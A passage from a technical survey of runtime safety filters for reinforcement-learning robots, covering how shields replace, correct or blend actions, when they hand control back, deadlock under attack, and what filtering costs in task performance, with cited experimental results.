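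For some tasks, no one can write D down. A robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate may land it correctly or flip it over, depending on the egg's weight and the amount of oil, which its camera can't measure. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, try to learn the range of disturbances from recordings. Their method, LUCID, starts from a world model that predicts a spread of possible next states from camera images. If the same movement sometimes flipped the egg in the recordings, the spread should include both outcomes. The adversary picks the worst prediction within a permitted distance of the model's own, and the robot picks the action whose worst case is least bad.

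The difficulty is keeping the adversary from producing impossible events. Seo and Bajcsy measure distance with the KL divergence, which is already part of the world model's training, and exclude predicted states that look unlike anything in the data. They set the limits with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses recorded examples to find a range wide enough to contain a specified share of new ones.

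A simulated car whose steering command sometimes reverses illustrates the problem. Turning right to avoid an obstacle is risky because a reversal would steer the car left into the obstacle. Driving straight past is safe because reversing a steering command of zero changes nothing. If D is too wide, the adversary can simulate a swerve even when the command is to drive straight, so the safe action looks dangerous too. The example also shows an exception to the rule that a patch cannot counter a command altered after the shield. If the designer knows that the only possible alteration is a reversal, the shield can allow only commands that are safe whether or not they are reversed.

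On a real Franka robot arm, a safety filter with LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. In another test, choosing the sampled action with the best worst-case prediction raised the robot's success rate from 35% to 70%. These results concern natural variation in objects and surfaces. LUCID learns its range of outcomes from recordings and deliberately excludes states unlike them. An attacker who greased the spatula far more heavily than anyone had during data collection could therefore produce an outcome outside the range LUCID's adversary was limited to.

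## Handing over control and giving it back

Even with an accurate critic and a well-trained safety policy, a patch can hand over control too late to prevent a crash, or give it back so soon that the task never finishes. Designers also have to choose what to do with the task policy's action at the handover. Most patches described so far discard it, but a shield can also correct it slightly or mix it with the safety policy's action.

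### Replacing, correcting or blending an action

As in the safety game, let V(s) be the smallest margin that the safety policy can ensure from state s, and let f(s,a,d) be the next state. A shield that replaces the whole action at the last safe moment follows the rule

$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{task}} & \text{if }\min_{d\in D}V(f(s,a_{\text{task}},d))\ge 0\\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

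A control barrier function supports smaller corrections. It is a score that stays at zero or above in a safe region, together with a limit on how fast the score may fall. Conventional versions need the machine's equations of motion to predict the score after each possible action. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, avoid this by using a critic that already scores states and actions together. Their filter, the Q-CBF, solves

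$$\min_a\;\|a-a_{\text{task}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(s,a)\ge\kappa\,V(s)$$

where κ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the margin that must survive each step. The safety policy's own action preserves the whole margin, so from a safe state at least one action always passes. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* extends the rule to attacks by requiring that $\min_d Q(s,a,d)\ge\kappa V(s)$. Finding the worst disturbance for every candidate action would take too long, so a trained adversary that sees the candidate supplies one.

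A blend mixes the two policies at every step. In AutoSafe, which Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, the executed action is

$$a=(1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,a_{\text{safe}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{e^{p(1-m)}-1}{e^{p}-1}$$

Here m is the current safety margin, scaled so that 1 is clearly safe and 0 is the boundary. The safety policy's share λ rises from 0 to 1 as m falls. A larger p delays most of that rise until the boundary is close. If the monitor detects an imminent violation, λ jumps to 1.

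The braking robot from the first section shows the difference. It moves at 1.5 metres per second, brakes at up to 1 metre per second squared and acts every half second. The task policy would keep it moving. The table shows how hard each rule makes it brake, in metres per second squared, with κ at 0.8, p at 2 and a margin of 2.5 metres counting as clearly safe.

| Distance from table | Margin if it brakes now | Full replacement | Smallest correction | Blend |
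|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.875 m | 0 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 m | 0.375 m | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

The other rules brake early and gently, while full replacement brakes late and as hard as it can. But the blend is safe here only because p is small. With p at 6, it would brake at 0.41 in the second row, and half a second later braking could no longer prevent a collision. A monitor that checks only the current state would miss this unless the boundary included a buffer. AutoSafe learns p along with the task policy to increase reward. Cao and colleagues found that p rose, delaying intervention, as the task's goal moved further from the safety policy's.

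Blending can also turn two safe actions into a dangerous one. If the task policy swerves left around a table and the safety policy swerves right, an equal mixture drives straight into the table. Cao and colleagues point out that any mixture of two permitted commands is itself permitted, but this only means that the motors can execute it.

An attacker who controls the proposed action has a different degree of influence under each rule. Under full replacement, a blocked command has no influence. Under AutoSafe, the attacker's command keeps a weight of 1 − λ, which makes this the blended attack of Tessler and colleagues with the safety policy as the victim. Under the smallest correction, the robot takes the permitted action closest to the attacker's command. With κ at 0.8, a persistent attacker could shrink the margin from 1.875 metres to 0.2 metres in ten steps and hold the robot near the edge,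 where even a small error in the critic matters.

### How the three rules performed

*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* reports a test in which an adversary pushed the body of a simulated Unitree Go2 robot with up to 50 newtons of force. The robot stayed safe in all 50 runs with the smallest correction, in 38% with full replacement and in 16% with no filter. Full replacement also made the robot chatter, switching between policies so often that it hardly moved forward. The paper plausibly attributes full replacement's poor results to last-minute intervention magnifying the critic's errors. But the attacker in the test was the same network that the Q-CBF uses to check an action, so the filter could account for the pushes in advance. The safety policy used for full replacement had trained against a different adversary. The 62-point gap between the two methods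 therefore probably overstates the smallest correction's advantage against an unfamiliar attacker.

Oh and colleagues compared the two rules without an attacker, using the same critic for both. Eighty-three people drove a simulated racing car at Silverstone, either with one of the filters or unassisted. The smallest correction intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for full replacement, but its average change to the driver's commands was smaller, at 0.184 compared with 0.305. Drivers felt more in control with the smallest correction, and the filters did not differ significantly in safety.

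Cao and colleagues tested all three kinds of rule on agents that were still learning. The table gives the average return and number of safety violations over five runs.

| Task | No filter | Full replacement | Smallest correction | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 479 / 74 | 385 / 0 | 448 / 44 | 478 / 0 |
| Regulating blood glucose | −155 / 24 | −124 / 0 | −143 / 13 | −131 / 0 |
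| Flying a quadrotor to a goal | 0.6 / 2,437 | 17.5 / 50 | 132 / 877 | 741 / 0 |
| Walking on four legs | 602 / 1,896 | 1,881 / 0.2 | 13 / 17,502 | 2,015 / 0 |

AutoSafe had no violations on any task. Full replacement was nearly as safe except on the quadrotor, and did slightly better on glucose. The gap in return on the walking task is small next to AutoSafe's standard deviation of 758. The smallest correction did much worse here than on the Go2, but this filter used a conventional barrier function instead of a learned Q, so the quality of the barrier may matter more than the choice of rule.

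AutoSafe's clearest advantage is in learning. When a shield replaces an action completely, the outcome no longer depends on what the task policy proposed, so the policy learns little about how to avoid the next intervention. AutoSafe blends the two policies' actions, so the outcome still depends partly on the proposal. In another cart-pole test, the safety policy pulled the cart to the centre while the task rewarded a position 0.1 or 0.2 metres away. With full replacement, the rate of interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, while AutoSafe's reliance on the safety policy kept declining. AutoSafe also learned safely in three runs on a physical cart-pole, with a Raspberry Pi computing actions 50 times a second. Someone patching a finished agent would gain only the smoother movement. AutoSafe needs a safety policy and monitor designed from a model of the machine, and none of its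 tests included an attacker.

### Switching too late

A shield that lets the task policy continue until a simulation predicts a violation can switch to the safety policy too late. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a three-state example. From the starting state, the safety policy stays put and the task policy moves to a middle state, from which both policies lead to the unsafe state. A shield that simulates one step ahead allows the move because the middle state is not itself unsafe, and a violation is then inevitable. Simulating further ahead doesn't solve the problem, because for any fixed number of steps there can be a longer chain of states from which neither policy can avoid a violation.

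For the braking robot, the doomed states are those in which it is moving too fast to stop before it reaches the table. Braking from speed v at rate b takes a distance of v²/(2b). Suppose the brakes respond 0.2 seconds after the command, and the robot keeps following its previous command until then. The values below show how far away the table must be for each proposed action to leave room to stop.

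| Proposed action | Travelled before the brakes respond | Speed by then | Braking distance | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake now | 0.30 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.125 m | 1.425 m |
| Keep going for one step | 1.05 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.125 m | 2.175 m |
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² for one step | 1.295 m | 2.2 m/s | 2.42 m | 3.715 m |

At 2 metres, the robot could still stop, but the shield must already refuse to let it continue. The shield must start refusing an attacker's command to accelerate at almost twice the distance at which it starts refusing the task policy's ordinary command.

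A fixed look-ahead of T seconds at constant speed leaves enough room only if

$$T\ge 0.7+\frac{v}{2b}$$

where 0.7 seconds is one time step plus the brake delay. This is 1.45 seconds at 1.5 metres per second and 2.2 seconds at 3, so a look-ahead of 1.5 seconds that works at the lower speed would cause a crash at the higher one.

The remedy is to check against the *recoverable set*, the safe states from which this particular safety policy can stay safe indefinitely. If an action would take the robot out of that set, the shield hands control to the safety policy. Miller and colleagues prove that this rule is safe, then show that it can be too cautious. In their second example, the safety policy crashes from the middle state, but the task policy returns to the start and could run forever without a violation. The rule still never lets the task policy act. An owner might want to relax the rule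 if accidents are the only concern, but should keep it if attacks are a concern too, because from the middle state a single hostile command causes a violation that the safety policy cannot prevent.

Miller and colleagues relax it by training the switch itself with reinforcement learning. The switch earns a reward for each step the task policy controls and pays a penalty for a violation:

$$\text{penalty}=-\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^{n}(1-\gamma)}$$

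Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and n is the number of states. The penalty is large enough to outweigh all possible rewards even if the violation comes n steps later. The experiments used the maximum episode length in place of n. With a reward of 1, a discount of 0.995 and 400 steps, the penalty is about −1,485. An optimal switch is then safe whenever a safe one exists, but training may not find an optimal switch.

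In simulations of vehicles following a leader, the trained switch caused no violations, while switches based on look-ahead sometimes did. It often increased the task policy's share of control by more than 50%, though in two of the five scenarios a look-ahead switch gave the task policy more time. These gains depend on the task policy behaving as it did during training, an assumption that would not hold under malware.

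### When to give control back

Rahman and colleagues return control in AdvEx-RL as soon as the task policy proposes an action that scores below the threshold. This wastes little time but invites rapid switching. At the other extreme, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, describe the traditional Simplex design as leaving the backup controller in charge forever once it has taken over. Their own design requires stronger evidence to return control than to keep it:

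```
if the task policy is in control
  if its action would leave the recoverable set
    hand over to the safety policy
else
  simulate the task policy for T steps
  if no simulated action would trigger a handover
    return control to the task policy
```

A simpler version returns control once the machine is more than a distance ε from the nearest state that would trigger a handover. The printed formula uses the farthest such state, which can't be what Phan and colleagues intended. They used the simulation test for an inverted pendulum and an artificial pancreas, and the distance test for a ground rover, and found that the exact values of T and ε mattered little. Neither version affects safety as long as the shield still checks every action after the return. A fixed waiting time would also reduce switching, but it wouldn't depend on whether the danger had passed.

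Returning control makes more sense if the task policy has stopped making the mistake. Phan and colleagues keep the task policy running in "shadow mode" while the safety policy is in control. At each step, the task policy proposes an action, a simulator predicts the result, and the task policy trains on that prediction. Any action that would have triggered a handover receives a large negative reward. Recovery RL's relabelling also records rejected actions but adds no such penalty.

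Phan and colleagues tested the penalty on the pendulum with two training algorithms. They trained each policy for a million steps, either on the safety policy's replacement actions or on its own rejected actions with the penalty. From 1,000 random starting states, the policies trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, and those trained with the penalty never did. Retraining changes the agent's weights and needs an accurate simulator, so it is more than a patch. It also can't help when the bad actions come from malware instead of the policy, and an attacker who falsifies the sensors could corrupt the retraining.

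Another approach is to decide in advance where the machine should end up. Begzadić, Shinde and colleagues (2025), in *Back to Base*, designed a filter that lets an agent pursue its task but keeps it able to reach a chosen base region, such as a charging station, by a deadline. Its value V(s,t) is zero or more if the agent can still get there safely in the time left, whatever the permitted disturbances. The filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies

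$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\min_{d\in D}\nabla V\cdot \dot s(s,a,d)\ge-\alpha(V)$$

where $\dot s$ is the rate of change of the state and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The left side is the worst-case rate at which V changes, including the effect of time running out. The closer V is to zero, the less the filter lets it fall. A robot that needs 10 seconds to reach its dock and has 30 left can spend about 20 on its task before the filter takes it home.

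Begzadić and colleagues trained an agent to swing up a pole on a cart. The base was a state in which the pole hung almost still near one end of the track. Without a filter, 99.4% of training runs were unsafe. A filter that only avoided danger reduced this to 0.56%, and the base filter reduced it to 0.07%. When each run began where the last one ended, with no reset by hand, the base filter had no unsafe runs. The method assumes that the agent can stay safely in the base once it arrives. It also relied on a known model with only four state variables, and a policy trained with the filter still needs the filter after training.

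### Deadlock

Rahman and colleagues attribute deadlock between the task policy and the safety policy to a weakness in the task policy or to outside interference. They also note that a deadlock can be a useful refuge for an expensive robot until someone rescues it. However, a deadlock also achieves the goal of an attacker who wants to stop a delivery.

An attacker needs little skill to trap the robot in a loop where it never crashes and never reaches the door. Malware can issue a command to drive at the table whenever the task policy would otherwise regain control, and the shield blocks it every time. If control returns immediately, each blocked command delays the robot by about one step, so the attacker has to keep interfering. If the patch enforces a wait of 20 steps, each blocked command delays the robot by 20 steps, and interfering in fewer than 5% of steps can keep control away from the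 task policy almost permanently. The delay that prevents accidental chattering therefore makes deliberate obstruction easier. Limiting the number of handovers, then having the robot return to base and call for help, would at least end the loop.

To check for deadlocks in AdvEx-RL, Rahman and colleagues ran 100,000 test episodes in three environments, with adversarial attack rates from 0% to 100%. A detector with a 20-step look-ahead found no cycles in AdvEx-RL or the methods it was compared with. Most of those methods have only one policy, so they could not have had this kind of deadlock.

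The detector would miss any cycle longer than 20 steps. Suppose the robot moves a quarter of a metre per step and the shield returns control after a retreat of 1 metre. Four steps back and four forward make an eight-step cycle, which the detector could find. If the shield requires a 3-metre retreat, the cycle takes 24 steps and the detector misses it, though the robot is just as stuck. A cycle can also be hard to recognise if noise makes the robot return to a slightly different position each time, or if the robot drifts sideways along the table while moving back and forth.

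At a 100% attack rate, the task policy never acts, so nothing deliberately steers the agent to its goal, and many runs should stall or wander. That no deadlocks were found even at this rate suggests that the detector catches only a narrow kind of failure. The Go2 that chattered under attack is better evidence of the risk, since it hardly moved forward with full replacement. A more useful test would flag any run in which the agent gets no closer to its goal for a set time.

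Such a test would also catch stalls that involve no switching. If the door is directly behind a wide table, the smallest safe correction may be to slow down and stop rather than turn left or right. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) cites several studies of these unwanted resting points, including one that also covers endless cycles.

### Switching among several robust policies

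A patch chooses between two policies, but an agent could have more and switch between them as the attack changes. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, do this for a simulated drone that must reach a destination without hitting moving obstacles. To prepare the drone for different strengths of interference, they train several task policies against adversaries that control different shares of a blended action. They also keep an ordinary policy.

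Discounted Thompson sampling selects the policy to use. In its standard form, the software counts good and bad outcomes for each policy, draws a random estimate of each policy's success rate from those counts, and picks the policy with the highest estimate. Estimates vary widely for policies with few recorded outcomes, so those policies still get tried occasionally. All the counts shrink by a fixed factor at each step so that older outcomes count for less.

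With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that has long succeeded every time has a success count of about 10. If a new attack then makes it fail every time, its failures outweigh its successes after seven steps. Without the discount, a policy with 1,000 past successes would need 1,000 failures to offset them. Seven failures are still far too many if each is a collision, so the method needs an earlier warning. Panda and Guo use the change an attack causes in the distribution of the policy's value estimates as that warning.

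Panda and Guo tested a drone that selects among policies, using calculated changes to its observations and spoofed signals. It flew shorter paths and had more conflict-free flights than drones using a single robust policy. They also prove that the selection converges on the best available policy as the attack changes.

The proof concerns long-run performance and does not rule out a crash while the software is learning which policy works. The method also needs at least one prepared policy that can handle the attack, and the attack must last long enough for the software to identify that policy. An attacker who changes tactics every few steps could keep the selection out of date. Spoofed observations might also distort the value estimates used to detect the attack. Every policy in the set pursues the task, so a drone would have no safety policy to fall back on if none of them could handle an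 attack.

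## What a patch costs in task performance

A patched robot that never crashes can still do its task badly. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because any safe robot has to go round if the quickest route to the door clips a table. The patch adds other losses. It may block safe actions, and after each handover the safety policy spends time moving the robot away from danger instead of towards the door. A task policy that hasn't learned what the shield allows may also keep proposing an action that the shield rejects. A combined score such as AdvEx-RL's Success-safety(%) doesn't separate these causes.

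### How the threshold shifts the loss

In an example crossing of 100 steps, one proposal would cause a collision, and each handover adds 5 steps. With invented but plausible error rates, three thresholds might compare as follows.

| Threshold | Safe actions blocked | Dangerous action missed | Steps per crossing | Steps per delivery, repairs take 400 | Steps per delivery, repairs take 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
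| 0.1 | 12 | 1% | 165 | 171 | 217 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 5% | 120 | 147 | 389 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 20% | 110 | 238 | 1,388 |

Each delivery takes (L + mR)/(1 − m) steps on average, where L is the length of a crossing, m is the chance of a miss and R is the repair time. This treats a crossing that ends in a crash as if it had run its full length. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 saves 45 steps of needless braking per crossing, which is worth the extra collisions if repairs are quick, but not if they take 5,000 steps.

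Performance is worse at every threshold when the task policy keeps proposing the same dangerous action. Each repeat causes another handover and gives the critic another chance to miss the danger. If the policy makes the proposal four times per crossing and a repair takes 400 steps, a delivery takes 257 steps at a threshold of 0.3 and 204 at 0.1. The best threshold is now lower, but a delivery still takes much longer than the 147 steps it took before. Tuning the shield can't recover that loss, because the task policy causes it.

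### What a perfect filter preserves

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, ask how much a patch must cost if the shield makes no mistakes. Let Ω* be the largest set of states from which some policy can stay safe forever with certainty. In a state s, the safe actions $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ are those that are certain to leave the robot inside Ω*. A *perfect safety filter* φ turns each proposed action a into an executed action φ(s,a) such that

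$$\phi(s,a)\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)\;\text{ for every } a,\qquad \phi(s,a)=a\;\text{ for every } a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

A patch that meets this definition always produces a safe action and never alters one that was already safe. The definition does not specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one, but it rules out some designs from the previous section. A blend changes safe actions whenever the safety policy has any weight. The smallest-correction rule also changes them when κ is above zero. With κ at 0.8, it made the robot brake 3 metres from the table, where carrying on was still safe.

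Oh and colleagues prove that a task policy trained and then used with the same perfect filter can earn as much reward as the best policy that never violates safety. The robot also stays safe throughout task training if each run starts inside Ω*.

A single decision near a table shows why. Counting future rewards, driving straight is worth 5 but makes a collision unavoidable, going round is worth 2, and braking is worth 0. The filter turns "straight" into "brake". A robot training through the filter can therefore collect 0, 2 or 0, and the best is 2. A robot allowed only safe actions chooses between 2 and 0, and the best is again 2. In general,

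$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\big[r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\big]=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\big]$$

where s′ is the state that follows the executed action. The two sides are equal because the actions that can come out of the filter are exactly the safe ones. The filter's first property keeps unsafe actions out, and its second ensures that no safe action goes missing. The best return with the filter and the best return under the safety constraint thus satisfy the same equation. With γ below 1, that equation has only one solution, so the two returns are equal in every state. If training stops slightly short of the optimum in the filtered environment, the patched robot falls short of the best safe return by the same amount at most.

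In practice, a filter may also block going round, which leaves the robot with 0 instead of 2, or it may miss the danger and allow the collision. The theorem also requires certainty that the robot will stay safe. If the wheels can slip by any distance, however improbably, no state meets that requirement, so Ω* is empty and the theorem applies to no state.

The theorem also compares the patched robot with the best safe robot, which may achieve very little. In the five-cell corridor from the section on safety games, only the two cells farthest from the table were safe against shoves. If the robot had to fetch a parcel from cell 1, a perfect filter would never let it reach the parcel, so its return would be zero. The theorem would still hold, because the best safe return is also zero.

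For someone patching a finished agent, the crucial condition is that the task policy trains with the filter active. The policy needs no model of the filter and no extra reward terms. A frozen policy that learned to drive straight will keep proposing to drive straight. The filter brakes each time, so the robot earns 0 when it could have earned 2. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies that reported this kind of chattering in agents unaware of their filters.

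### Tests with good and bad filters

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car inside a square wall. One task was to reach a goal while avoiding four pillars, and the other rewarded driving fast along a circle. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by 100 steps of a learned safety policy, and approved the action if the car could come to rest. The other checked a critic's score against a threshold. They compared these filters with a plain agent whose training episodes ended at a violation, and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which trains one policy within a budget for expected violations.

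Over five runs per task, the car with the simulation filter had no violations during task training. Its return was about the same as the plain agent's in the goal task and clearly higher in the circle task. The critic-based filter allowed some violations, though fewer than either alternative, and did not reduce returns.

These results support the theory, but the method of comparison favours the filters. Their safety policy trained for 2 million steps before the comparison began, and the violation counts leave out that training. The task policies trained for only 100,000 or 150,000 steps. Oh and colleagues also tried several thresholds for the critic-based filter and kept the one with the best return and the fewest violations, which was 0.4 for the goal task and 0.1 for the circle task.

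Goodall and Belardinelli's tests of RECREG, which scores actions by what the safety policy could do next, show more clearly how much a filter's quality matters. In one test environment, a small version of Pac-Man, the agent must stay safe with a probability of at least 99%. They tried a shield computed from the true rules of the game, another computed from rules estimated during play, and a third that learned risk scores directly.

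| Shield in the Pac-Man game | Average return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.989 | 39.6% |
| True rules | 0.995 | 99.7% |
| Estimated rules | 0.063 | 98.4% |
| Learned risk scores | 0.912 | 89.4% |

With the true rules, making the agent safe did not reduce its task performance. With estimated rules, the agent was nearly as safe but almost stopped scoring, presumably because the shield blocked harmless moves. With learned scores, it kept most of its return but missed the safety requirement by a wide margin. The true-rules figures come from a separate set of runs, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large.

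### Learning from rejected proposals

A filter can make training harder because it can turn different proposed actions into the same one. Suppose steering angles up to 10 degrees are safe and the filter reduces anything larger to 10. Proposals of 11, 20 and 40 degrees then have identical results. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. If the best angle is 5 degrees and the policy currently proposes 40, a small change in the proposal doesn't affect the reward, and learning can stall.

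The usual remedy is a penalty in proportion to the size of the correction:

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,\phi(s,a))-w\,\lVert a-\phi(s,a)\rVert$$

With w at 0.1 per degree, a proposal of 40 degrees incurs a penalty of 3 and one of 20 degrees a penalty of 1, so the policy learns to move towards the safe range. Under a perfect filter, the penalty does not lower the best attainable return, because the policy can avoid it by proposing the safe action itself.

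Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of including the filter in training. One treats the filter as part of the environment, as Recovery RL's relabelling does. The other makes it the last layer of the policy and calculates how changes in the proposal affect the executed action. In the steering example, the calculated effect is exactly zero for every proposal above 10 degrees. A critic that learns from experience only approximates this flat region, and its errors may leave some slope that training can follow. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, but with suitable penalties that approach could match or beat treating the filter as part of the environment.

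Goodall and Belardinelli use a blunter signal for cases in which reward and safety conflict. Their safety-aware update gives every rejected action a value of zero:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)\leftarrow\begin{cases}\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\right] & \text{if the shield allows } a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They worry that a shield that is still learning may let through a dangerous action that earns a high reward, and that the task policy may keep proposing that action after the shield has learned to block it. They argue that relabelling doesn't solve this problem. For a perfect filter, the theorem of Oh and colleagues implies that relabelling does solve it, because it trains the task policy in exactly the filtered environment.

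In practice, the methods differ in how far apart they value the detour and "straight". With γ at 0.99 and a detour that reaches the door in 10 steps, the detour is worth 0.904. If the shield turns "straight" into one step of braking, relabelling values "straight" at 0.895, a 1% gap that a neural network could easily get wrong. The safety-aware update values "straight" at 0, so the detour is clearly better.

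A value of 0 for rejected actions makes sense only if rewards are never negative, which the convergence proof assumes. Many tasks subtract 1 point per step to encourage speed. In such a task, the same detour would be worth about −9.6, so the task policy would learn to propose only rejected actions, because their value of 0 is higher. Giving rejected actions the lowest possible value would avoid this problem.

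Goodall and Belardinelli also bound the loss when the shield makes a mistake with probability δ. The error in the learned values is at most on the order of

$$\frac{\delta\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step. With δ at 1%, a maximum reward of 1 and γ at 0.9, the bound is 1 out of a possible total of 10. With γ at 0.99, it is 100 out of a possible 100, so it rules nothing out. Long tasks need a far more accurate shield before this kind of guarantee means anything.

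The version of RECREG for camera images leaves out the safety-aware update. Its task policy trains for reward alone, on imagined runs in which no shield intervenes, so it resembles a patched agent whose training did not account for the patch. The table compares this version with the same learning system without a shield in three simulated navigation tasks.

| Task | Return: no shield | Return: RECREG | Violation rate: no shield | Violation rate: RECREG |
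|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, simpler course | 22.2 | 17.3 | 0.056 | 0.005 |
| Point robot, harder course | 20.6 | 7.9 | 0.188 | 0.021 |
| Car | 17.4 | 7.6 | 0.084 | 0.004 |

The shield removed at least about 90% of the violations, but the agents lost between 22% and 62% of their return. Some of that loss was unavoidable, since the unshielded agents took shortcuts through hazards. It is unclear from the results how much of the return a task policy trained with the shield would have recovered. A shield can avoid lowering the return when safe behavior also helps with the task. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine had to avoid enemies and surface before its oxygen ran out, and it scored at least as well with RECREG as without a shield.

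### Two robots in a touchdown game

Wu and colleagues extend the perfect-filter result to contests, where the best move depends on an opponent. Their method, S2C (Safety to Competence), first trains a safety filter with MAGICS and then trains a task policy with that filter in place. The theory covers two-player zero-sum games in which a player who violates safety loses immediately.

They measure a policy by its *exploitability*, the gap between the result that perfect play would guarantee and the result against the opponent best able to beat it:

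$$\text{expl}(\pi)=V^*-\min_{\text{opponent}}J(\pi,\text{opponent})$$

Here V* is the value of the game under perfect play and J is the policy's expected payoff. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching policies, and in such a game each policy then has zero exploitability. A safe action must now keep the player inside its robust safe set whatever the opponent does next.

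By the theorem, if two policies are in equilibrium when both act through perfect filters, their executed behaviour is also in equilibrium in the original game, as long as both players commit to safe actions. If one player could gain in the original game by switching to another safe policy, that player could gain just as much by switching to it in the filtered game, because the filter never alters safe actions. This would contradict the assumption that the two policies are in equilibrium in the filtered game.

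If the filter is imperfect, the argument fails where the player switches. When the filter wrongly blocks a safe sidestep, neither robot encounters that move in training, and an opponent without the filter can use it to win. Wu and colleagues leave open how large the resulting loss in performance is.

The theorem's guarantee also fails against a reckless opponent, because it covers only opponents that follow safe policies. An attacker whose machine is expendable has good reason to be reckless. Its robot might cut a corner, fall in 10% of games and win the rest, for a net win rate (wins minus losses) of 0.8. No safe policy would take that risk. A perfect filter would still keep the other robot from violating its own safety constraints, because safe actions allow for anything the opponent might do, but that robot could lose the game.

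Wu and colleagues tested S2C in a simulated game between two four-legged Unitree Go2 robots on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. Each robot started at one end and tried to reach the other's line first. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The methods compared with S2C trained one policy for both winning and safety. They did this by ending the episode at a violation, applying a fixed penalty, using CPO, or applying a Lagrangian penalty that adapts during training. Five policies per method played a round-robin tournament, with 31,200 games for each method.

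S2C won 76.5% of its games. It stayed safe in 90.0%, so its filter was far from perfect. Its exploitability was 0.11, meaning that the strongest opponent in the tournament won 11 percentage points more of its games against S2C than it lost. The other methods had exploitabilities of 0.54 to 0.75. S2C achieved these results even though the tournament included reckless robots without filters, which fall outside the theorem's conditions. However, nobody trained an opponent specifically to beat S2C, so its true exploitability, against the best possible opponent, could be much higher.

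They then ran an attack-and-defence version of the game with a real robot and a human opponent, ten times in each role.

| Method | Attacking: touchdowns | Attacking: safe runs | Defending: line held | Defending: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Episode ends at violation | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Fixed penalty | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
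| Lagrangian penalty | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| CPO | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

S2C's lead over the next method is three successes in 20 runs, which could easily be chance. However, the human reached higher peak speeds against S2C than against any other method, so S2C's task was probably harder. Safety scores can be misleading on their own. As a defender, CPO never violated a constraint (last column) because it wandered across the field and left the human alone.

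### Adding the filter afterwards

The most useful experiment for anyone patching a finished agent added S2C's filter to each of the four competing methods at deployment, without further training. Each cell shows the result without the filter, then with it.

| Training method | Symmetric game: wins | Symmetric game: safe | Attack and defence: wins | Attack and defence: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
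| Episode ends at violation | 56.0% / 51.3% | 84.2% / 87.6% | 68.1% / 46.0% | 69.7% / 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% / 53.5% | 75.9% / 89.2% | 51.4% / 41.6% | 68.9% / 76.6% |
| CPO | 37.6% / 40.5% | 65.3% / 84.3% | 22.3% / 30.6% | 46.9% / 71.4% |
| Lagrangian penalty | 37.2% / 44.6% | 69.1% / 91.5% | 63.0% / 49.5% | 67.6% / 75.7% |
| S2C (filter in training too) | – / 76.5% | – / 90.0% | – / 77.5% | – / 87.9% |

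In the symmetric game, the filter raised safe rates by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. Because a violation loses the game, win rates should have changed more. The Lagrangian robots avoided violations in another 22.4% of their games but won only about a third of those. In the rest, they stayed on their feet but did not win. Wu and colleagues explain that these robots had not learned to work with the filter and in some states kept proposing actions that it overrode.

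The cleanest comparison is between S2C and the Lagrangian robots with the filter. They used the same filter, network design and learning algorithm and were about equally safe, but S2C won 76.5% of its games and the Lagrangian robots won 44.6%. Most of that gap probably comes from training with the filter.

Wu and colleagues discuss the ablation only for the symmetric game, but patches did worse in the attack-and-defence game. There, the filter lowered the win rate of three of the four methods by 9.8 to 22.1 points. The robots trained by ending episodes at a violation lost the most, about a third of their wins, and became no safer. Results for that method varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points in win rate before the filter, but a fall of 22 points is large even given that variation.

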